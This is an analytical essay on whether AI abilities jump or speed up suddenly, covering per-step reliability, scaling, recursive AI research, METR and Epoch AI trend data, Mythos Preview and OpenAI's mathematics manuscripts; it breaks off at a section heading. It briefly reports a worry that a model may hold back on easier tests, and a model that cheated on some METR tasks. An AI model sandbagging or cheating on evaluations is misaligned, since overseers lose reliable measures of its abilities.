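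The 30-step calculation partly supports MacAskill. At 90% reliability per step, an agent almost never completes 30 steps, but it completes 10 steps about a third of the time, so anyone testing shorter tasks would have warning before agents could complete the longer ones. But this kind of warning requires a task with shorter versions and a model that tries its best on them. Bensinger worries about a model that would behave differently once it could succeed, and testing it on easier tasks wouldn't settle whether it would.

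### Would different skills cross their thresholds together?

A shared cause doesn't guarantee that many skills will improve suddenly at once. Suppose every skill depends on the same per-step reliability, and the skills differ only in how many steps their tasks take. The model reaches 50% success on a 10-step task when its reliability is 93.3%, and on a 300-step task when it is 99.8%. Between those two points the error rate has to halve almost five times, which would take about 21 months at METR's pace.

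The success rate people need also depends on the task. A programmer can run tests on a model's code and throw away the failures, so a 50% success rate may be good enough. A pharmacist checking doses needs a rate much closer to 100%.

In the early record, skills appeared at very different sizes within a single family of models, even though size was their shared cause. In Wei and colleagues' list, GPT-3 could do three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for four and five digits. Among DeepMind's Gopher models, the ability to classify toxic comments appeared at 7.1 billion parameters and an improvement in truthfulness at 280 billion. For LaMDA, writing out the working began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, after training in the technique, but with mathematical word problems only at 68 billion.

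Some abilities did appear at about the same model size, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. This may be partly because the tested models were far apart in size. GPT-3's two largest versions had 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any ability that emerges between those sizes would seem to appear at 175 billion.

A frontier release could likewise cross several thresholds at once. If per-step reliability rose from 95% to 99% in one release and to 99.9% several releases later, users would notice the gain first on 30-step tasks and later on 300-step tasks. If a larger model or a new training method raised it from 95% to 99.9% in one release, success would rise from 21% to 97% on 30-step tasks and from almost nothing to 74% on 300-step tasks.

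## What could raise many skills at once, and what would hold them back?

Developers would have to change how they build or use their models for reliability per step to rise from 95% to 99.9% in one release. Researchers have suggested four causes that could improve many skills together: a much larger model, a new way of learning, better use of skills a model already has, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

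### A much larger model

A language model learns by predicting text on subjects from contract law to chemistry. A larger model trained with more computing power predicts nearly all of this text better, so many skills should improve at once. Ruan and colleagues' results fit this, since the general score within each family of models rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, so a tenfold increase normally takes about 20 months. If a developer makes the whole increase in one release, six months after its previous one, the new model's compute is 14 months ahead of the usual trend. Its lead in ability would be smaller, because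 ability normally improves partly through better training methods, and those have had only six months to improve.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Mythos Preview is larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and that Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of that size usefully. He sees no break in the trend once he allows for the extra size and the time that had passed, but he calls the renewed ability to increase size "effectively a trend break" in itself. A forecaster who knew the next model's size could have expected much of the gain, but outsiders usually have only release dates, and anyone extrapolating from those would have been surprised.

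Others thought the model was far above trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) converted the model's score on Anthropic's version of the ECI into a time horizon of 87 hours, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. METR tested a weaker version of the model, and the upper end of its interval was 55 hours. Even allowing for the difference between versions, 87 hours looks too high.

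Ramez Naam, who gives a sceptic's view of self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), objected that the comparison was too narrow. By his calculation, Mythos Preview broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not for the industry. Earlier Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's on the index, and Mythos Preview was slightly ahead. Mowshowitz replied that Claude models have weaknesses that lower their scores on this index, and that Mythos Preview should share them, so it should be compared with earlier Claude models. His comparison is a fair way to forecast Anthropic's next model, but Naam's is more useful to a bank or a hospital, because a company that catches up with its rivals barely changes what the best available model can do.

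The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus questioned how broad the gain was, arguing that the model was tuned to particular things and was no better at biology than its predecessor. But Anthropic's own results, which Mowshowitz relays, show gains well outside programming. The score rose from 75.1% for Opus 4.6 to 89% on a test of reading scientific figures, and from 83% to 93% on a test of locating items on a computer screen. On a web research test that was close to saturation, it rose only from 83.7% to 86.9%. So the gain was fairly broad, though Marcus is right that some scores did not rise.

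Developers can't repeat such a step at every release. Two tenfold increases in a row would need a hundred times the compute, and chips and power stations take years to build. A larger model also costs more to run. Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview used 4.9 times fewer tokens on the web research test, so the total cost was about the same, but it won't save that many tokens on every task. A jump that comes from size is therefore more likely to be a one-time gain than the start of faster improvement.

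### A new way to learn

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) doubts that language models of any size will reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects a different kind of learning algorithm to get there suddenly.

His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. The cortex is a fairly uniform sheet of tissue, and its learning method has to be simple enough for the genome to specify. Yet people with the same basic brain design have worked out how to farm and how to build computers and rocket ships, none of which their ancestors evolved to do. An AI with a comparable learning method would bring the broadest of the four jumps, because any copy could learn a new profession for itself, without a separate research project for each one.

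Byrnes guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes also guesses that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take two years or less, and that one gaming graphics card might be enough for training, though he doesn't argue for the graphics card estimate in the essay.

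Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, answered in a comment on *Foom and doom 1* that a weaker version of the new algorithm would come first. To match top experts, this version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take time. Companies would also combine the early version with language models, so its benefits would become part of the existing trend. Greenblatt expects somebody to use a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

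Byrnes and Greenblatt both use the board game Go as evidence. Byrnes argues that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, shows that reaching the level of a skilled human is hard and going far beyond it is easy. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled human play to far beyond it takes 30 to 300 times more compute than reaching skilled human play, and adds that Go programs took many years to pass through the human range.

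Byrnes replied that the parts of a brain-like algorithm may add nothing to what language models can already do until nearly all of them are in place. Another commenter objected that evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain must have been useful when it appeared. A third pointed out that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until they add the last piece. None of this refutes Byrnes's existence proof, but the proof shows only that a better algorithm is possible. How sudden the jump would be depends on how useful the half-finished versions are, and the proof provides little evidence about that.

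#### Many small innovations, or a few large ones?

The history of language models supports the usual argument against expecting a sudden change of method less clearly than people tend to assume. The argument is that AI improves through many small innovations, each worth a few per cent.

Gundlach and colleagues reversed the design improvements in a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same quality. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Their effects also overlapped, since multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold reduction from an older design, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold.

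Two changes accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer in 2017 was by far the larger of the two. The other was a corrected rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. These figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and they leave out most improvements in data and all improvements applied after basic training.

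So most of the improvement came from one big idea, the Transformer, but it came gradually. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of quality to 29-fold at a better one, and companies gained the benefit over several years as they bought more computing power. Anyone watching the best models from year to year would have seen rapid but fairly steady progress.

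In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that better core algorithms, apart from the Transformer, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. He takes this to suggest that researchers soon get close to the best a given approach can do, and would do so again with a new approach. Much of the other progress, in his view, came from hardware and data. His example is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He guesses that this 600-fold saving combines 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from tuning the code to the machines.

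He says he is no expert on training language models, and calls the analogy weak evidence either way. It also partly weakens his case, because better data may have given the largest saving, and collecting it took years. A new kind of AI would avoid that delay only if it really needed so little data. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, are the nearest recent precedent for a new training method. They built on existing language models and didn't replace them, much as Greenblatt would expect.

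### Skill that was already there

A model may be able to do a job but lack the tools, memory or time it needs. Providing these can improve its performance without any new training. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called this "unhobbling" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In 2023, Tom Davidson and three colleagues surveyed such improvements, including better prompts and access to tools. They found that most improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost.

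Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of research on self-improving AI, describes a newer example. A system called ELITE revised the software around a model, such as its tools and working procedures, without changing the model. The score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, eliminating nearly two thirds of the failures. Such gains can spread quickly because nobody has to train or release a new model.

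More inference compute can also bring out skills that a model rarely shows in a single attempt. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will solve it at least once in 14 attempts about half the time, and at least once in 90 attempts 99% of the time. This is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. A programmer can run a test on all 90 attempts, but a client who wants advice on a divorce has no such test. Extra attempts should therefore improve skills with checkable answers together, but help much less with many others.

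Tools have a similar limit, since software for running code doesn't help with a tenancy dispute. But some tools are much more general. Accurate mouse clicking, for example, would help with almost every job that people do on a screen, so improving it could plausibly cause a broad jump. Inaccurate clicks may be one reason why METR found models so much worse at operating websites and desktop programs than at programming.

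A model also has only so much unused skill, so after one large improvement in tools, the next large gain may require a better model. Outsiders can't see how much skill is unused, so if a model is first tested with poor tools, a later gain from better tools can look like a sudden improvement in the model itself.

### AI that does AI research

The fourth cause could set off the others. If AI systems take over AI research, a better system can help build its successor, which can then do even more research. Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, developed a widely used model of this feedback.

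The model is about software efficiency, or how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains the model's central quantity, the returns to research (r).

Doubling the research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

Once AI does the research, twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If r is above 1, their extra work more than makes up for the fact that ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. In the simplest version, the time per doubling changes each time by a factor of

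2^(1/r − 1).

The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes six months and the number of chips stays fixed.

| Returns to research (r) | Change in time per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer each time | about 27 years |
| 1 | None | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter each time | about 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter each time | about 20 months |

Small differences in r matter a lot, and nobody knows r well. In a 2025 paper with Tom Houlden, Davidson used a central estimate of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for either a slowdown or an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that all such estimates so far rest on flawed data and models.

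#### The computing-power objection

Researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If a laboratory had a thousand times more researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting in a queue. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0.5 and compute C and labour L matter equally, research output is

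2 / (1/C + 1/L).

Starting from C = L = 1, ten times the labour raises output only 1.8-fold, and unlimited labour can at most double it. If σ is well above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ for AI companies using two models. In the baseline model, labour and compute were strong substitutes. In the alternative, which allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, σ was close to zero, so extra labour alone would achieve almost nothing. Data on both wages and research compute were limited. The dispute is over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments that need little compute.

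The Transformer's history suggests that sometimes they can't, because its advantage was much smaller at small scale. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on more powerful chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, so better methods can replace a lot of hardware. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the most valuable of those methods work best at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such methods can support a plausible argument either for or against an intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model of AI progress.

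People may be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI researchers doing more work per chip and taking over tasks that only humans could do before. In its model, research needs many different tasks, and the ones left to humans hold back the rest. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (November 2026), people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

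#### The evidence from Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have probably been improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

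Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the computing-power objection, in which extra research labour achieves nothing without more chips.

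There are good reasons for caution. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The early part of the acceleration probably had other causes, since Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains behind Mythos Preview to human research.

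The findings also don't show whether r is above 1. A single doubling of research speed is consistent with either a one-time speedup from AI help or continuing acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that the research work itself must have sped up by far more than a factor of two, because AI help doesn't supply more chips or data and researchers find the easiest ideas first. If that's right, AI is already contributing a lot, and bottlenecks are already offsetting much of that contribution.

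The breadth of the resulting gains is also uncertain. More efficient training should help with nearly everything, but METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. AI researchers can improve performance on those tasks fastest because they can measure progress.

### The case for continuity

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out a general argument against sudden jumps in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, and defended it in a long written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021. He still expected gradual progress to bring dramatic growth, with the world economy doubling within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% today.

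Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that does a job superbly, somebody will probably build one that does it slightly worse, and that one will already be worth a lot of money. Investors will then pay for improvements. With many well-funded teams searching, someone should soon find and use any cheap change that would make models ten times more useful, leaving mostly small gains for later.

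Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, but only humans have been to the moon. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a large gain in that ability could go unused for millions of years. He argued that AI developers constantly test their models for usefulness and wouldn't leave such a gain unused.

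Yudkowsky put much less trust in the developers. He thought that investors and researchers often overlook important ideas, and that people can't predict from a smooth curve of a model's prediction error which abilities will appear at the next point. He also doubted that people would see a warning in the economy, because regulation could keep AI out of housing or medicine until it was powerful enough to be dangerous.

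Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding questions on which they would bet differently. One was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score, each solving five of the six problems. This modestly favours Yudkowsky, by a factor of about two, but it is only weak evidence about how abruptly the skill arrived, as opposed to how early.

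Christiano's argument works best for improvements that many rich companies are looking for, which describes most work on language models. It's weaker for an approach that few people take seriously, which is the case Byrnes has in mind. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with huge profits at stake, but he points to wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin as ideas that people could have had years earlier. Competition also doesn't prevent every jump at a single company, as the increase in size behind Mythos Preview shows.

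### How often have past technologies jumped?

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, looked for jumps in the history of technology and published its main results in 2020. The researchers collected suggested examples and gathered data on 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each record was.

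AI Impacts found ten events that each moved a trend forward by more than a hundred years of progress at its previous rate, and judged the data solid enough to call these jumps robust. The events included the first nuclear weapons, the transatlantic telegraph of 1858 and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump, but this share overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. Even in this sample, trends averaged about one large jump per thousand years.

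The list offers some support for both sides. Nuclear weapons came from a new physical principle, as Byrnes's new kind of AI would come from a new learning method. The steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge were jumps largely because someone decided to pay for a much bigger ship or a much longer span than anyone had built before. The Paris Gun of 1918 set an altitude record, but its makers built it to shell Paris. Christiano's argument would not rule out a jump in a quantity that nobody was trying to improve.

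AI Impacts also examined two trends in AI. It found no jump of ten years or more in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the AlexNet system appeared in 2012.

However, ten years is a very demanding standard for a field that moves this fast. If time horizons double every four months, a model ten years ahead of trend would have a horizon about a billion times longer than expected. An eight-month lead would be far too small for AI Impacts to count, but it would still give banks and hospitals eight months less to prepare.

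## Has progress already jumped or sped up across domains?

A jump in AI ability equal to ten years of progress would be obvious, but detecting one equal to a few months takes careful analysis of trend data. The clearest case before Mythos Preview is the arrival of reasoning models in autumn 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI published a detailed study of whether progress had sped up since then.

### Eight curves, tested on later data

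In the study, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several sets of problems, and performance on WeirdML. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models have to write working code.

| Curve | What it implies about progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The same gain every year |
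| Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and slope |
| Line with at most one bend | The pace changes once, or never |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The pace keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The pace keeps rising, at a rate set by the exponent |
| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
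| Hyperbolic | The score becomes infinite on some future date |

A flexible curve usually matches past data better than a straight line, even if the pace of progress hasn't changed. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted later models' scores. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the errors in its predictions, mainly for the next six months. It then added the next model to the data, fitted the curves again and repeated the test. This test is more demanding than looking for a bend in past scores, the method that gave false alarms 38% of the time in Ho and colleagues' simulations.

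Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, because a company that splits one large gain across six updates sets more records. Epoch AI repeated the analysis on four versions of the data, including one that spread each gain evenly over the days between record-setting models. Its main conclusions held in all four.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

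The growth rate is less certain. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the two lines, and they imply very different scores a few years from now. The two-line fit also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to give those models a separate line.

The study also cannot show which change in the models was responsible, because within a few months developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, gave models more inference compute and had them write out their reasoning.

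WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained them for these conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real change could easily have gone undetected.

#### Why programming and mathematics?

The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so the developer needs a fast and reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded. A computer can run a program's tests or compare a numerical answer with the right one millions of times, but no such check exists for a eulogy or a plan to merge two school districts.

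The same property makes a benchmark easy to build, so researchers have the best trend data for the skills that developers could most easily train. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be less general than its headline result suggests. The study has no long series of scores for anything far from programming and mathematics, which seriously limits its value as evidence of a broad jump.

### The general trend since 2024

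In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the one for non-reasoning models, which equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

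OpenAI's o1, released that December, was about 16 months ahead of the trend line for non-reasoning models, or 12 to 18 months ahead given the uncertainty in o1's own score. That is a very large jump in capability on a general index.

No public model in the update has made a comparable break from the newer line. Thirteen reasoning models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and all were within two months of the line. The table shows the gaps for four of them, calculated from Epoch AI's scores.

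| Model | Release | ECI | Distance from the reasoning trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 1.4 months ahead |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 1.8 months behind |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 1.3 months ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | About two weeks ahead |

Epoch AI fitted the line to all thirteen models, which makes any jump among the latest ones look a little smaller. Mythos Preview is also missing from the list. If it had scored as high as Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, it would have been about two and a half months ahead of the line in April.

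Between June and mid-August no new model beat Fable 5, and the best score fell 2 points below the trend. The best score had been more than 3 points below it in November 2025, just before Gemini 3 Pro set a new record, so the recent gap isn't a sign of a slowdown. Extending the trend to 3 December 2026 gives a predicted score of about 169 for the next record-setting model, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175. Epoch AI collected its scores on 1 September, so they don't include the models released in November. If one of those models scored above 175, that would be good evidence of another break in the trend.

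#### Time horizons

METR's time horizons have also been growing faster, though estimates of the change differ. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 revision, puts growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024, which implies that the doubling time fell from over seven months to under four. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a much smaller speedup in the growth of time horizons, of 40% in October 2024.

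*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A developer that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by raising the share to 50%, but it can't get another 50-fold increase the same way.

The time horizons from mid-2026 are too uncertain to show whether this slowdown has begun. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. If time horizons double every four months, the lowest and highest figures are a year and a half of progress apart. In its November update,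 which included longer tasks, METR still described exponential growth in some capabilities.

### The slope in Anthropic's own data

The strongest evidence that Mythos Preview broke a general trend comes from Anthropic, which maintains its own version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The links between internal and public scores are sparse, so scores on Anthropic's index can't be compared directly with those on the public index.

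In the system card for Mythos Preview, the document that reports its test results, Anthropic fitted a line with one bend to these scores and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the result depends heavily on where the bend is placed. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. With the bend at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28-fold.

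Mythos Preview scored about 8 points above Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's chart. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken six months instead of two, so the model would be about four months ahead of trend. This is less than the higher ratio implies. Taken literally, that ratio means more than eight months of progress in two months, which would put the model over six months ahead. Two months is also too short a period to tell whether progress jumped once or sped up.

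METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic used another half-year of data. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If Mythos Preview had gained a one-off lead of four to six months and later models had returned to the old pace, growth over the year would have been roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times the old rate. METR's estimate therefore favours a sustained speed-up over a one-off jump, though the bottom of its interval only just allows for a jump. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable ways of analysing the data.

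Much of this speed-up may be specific to Anthropic, since METR's estimate is only 1.4 when all developers are included. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

The public ECI scores suggest that Anthropic's catching up with competitors also played a part. In late September 2025, Anthropic's best model was 3 points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Fable 5 had the highest score of any public model. Over those months, Anthropic's best score rose at about 22 points a year, compared with 14 for the overall frontier. This supports Naam's argument that Mythos Preview departed more from Anthropic's trend than from the industry's.

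#### What Anthropic attributed to AI

Anthropic wrote in its system card that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research". The people involved said that the AI models available at the time, from an earlier generation, had not helped significantly. This matters because a jump caused by AI research assistants might soon be followed by a faster one.

The claim applies only to the gains that Anthropic could identify, and it describes work done before Mythos Preview existed. *Claude Mythos #3* points out that any effect of using Mythos Preview for research would show up only some months later. Anthropic also said that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details of the advance were sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

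By November, Anthropic had changed its position. Cotra reports that it told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. To meet the threshold, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it. So the April jump probably came mainly from people's work, but AI may have contributed much more to the later growth.

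### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics is the second candidate for a jump, after software vulnerabilities. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

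TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them. Most problems got a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

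About 45% of the manuscripts (some 325) came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in its formal language. The other manuscripts are less certain, and OpenAI warned that some might contain errors. Only three were withdrawn in a day, but mathematicians will need much longer to check the rest by hand.

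#### Was it faster than before?

A count of results is hard to interpret without an earlier rate to compare it with. METR had tried to establish such a rate two months before, in August 2026. *How much has discovery accelerated?* gathers records of public discoveries and looks for a change in the slope of the trend around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR says mistakes probably remain.

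METR concluded that mathematical discovery had accelerated somewhat. Among five well-known lists of open problems, AI had contributed to three results in 2026:

- a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, from a list by Stephen Smale;
- a negative answer to Problem 44 on Ben Green's list of 100;
- a solution to half of Green's Problem 100.

Mathematicians had solved just under two problems a year from Green's list between 2019 and 2025, so three AI results from all the lists in about seven months were only weak evidence of acceleration. The number of problems solved from Paul Erdős's much longer list rose more clearly in 2026, but it also rose in 2024, which METR couldn't explain. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, though METR doesn't treat the number of papers as a count of discoveries.

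Compared with those figures, results on 372 problems in one day look like an enormous jump. This is partly because OpenAI published them all together, however long the model had taken to produce them. Many of the problems were also probably less important than those on Green's or Smale's lists.

Counting solved problems also exaggerates changes in ability, because a problem adds to the count only when the model's result is good enough to publish. Suppose the difficulties of the 4,000 problems follow a bell curve. A model that can solve the easiest 2% would need to improve by only about two thirds of a standard deviation to solve 9%, which would more than quadruple its number of solutions.

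The best test would be to give an earlier model the same 4,000 problems and the same compute. Without that comparison, the release shows that AI crossed an important threshold in mathematics, and probably that its ability rose quickly, but not how many months ahead of trend the model was.

The jump was broad within mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about other skills. A formal proof is one of the easiest things for a computer to check, so a developer would expect reinforcement learning to work best in mathematics. The short prompts can also be misleading because, as METR points out, a generic prompt may hide the expertise that went into choosing the problems, training the model and verifying its answers.

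### Where no comparable jump has appeared

METR's note reports that the discovery of software flaws had accelerated sharply. For example, the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. The contrast is greatest with optimisation (making a program or method more efficient), where METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records.

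- The chess program Stockfish gained about 50 Elo points a year from software changes between 2013 and 2026, with no recent speed-up. The only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster.
- Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems such as delivery routes, became about 1.4 times as fast over four annual releases. The last of these, in 2025, added only 0.6%.
- The best proved limit on how quickly computers can multiply very large matrices has barely moved since 2010, and people found every improvement.
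- In a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. Earlier contestants had made improvements of similar size.

Optimisation should be well suited to AI, since a computer can time a program as easily as it can check a proof. METR calls the result "somewhat of a puzzle", because researchers had reported in January 2026 that a simple model improved on the record for all five optimisation problems they tried. AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries to themselves, or people may have spent far more on looking for software flaws. Either way, easy checking doesn't seem to be enough on its own to produce a jump in public results.

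Evidence of a jump or speed-up is thinner for work that a computer can't easily check. Mertens and colleagues found no jump in performance on office tasks up to summer 2025, and self-driving was the slowest-growing skill in METR's comparison of domains. In its November 2026 update, METR still found models weaker at tasks that call for judgment.

Revenue reflects many kinds of work, but it is a poor substitute for a test of skill. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, total growth would have sped up even if each company had kept growing at the same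 rate.

Much of science lacks even a rough measure of this kind. METR notes that scientists usually judge a chemist's or biologist's work on its quality, which no single number captures. Teaching, nursing and negotiation have no long public series of scores comparable to the ECI or METR's time horizons, so a sudden improvement in those skills could go unmeasured.

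## How has the discovery of zero-days grown from one model release to the next?

Progress in finding software flaws is better documented publicly than progress in teaching or negotiation. In October 2024, Google reported one zero-day that an AI agent had found in a database program. By November 2026, Anthropic had a list of almost 38,000 suspected flaws. Models improved a great deal over that period, but these two figures measure different things, as do most of the figures published between them.

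### From one flaw to a thousand reports

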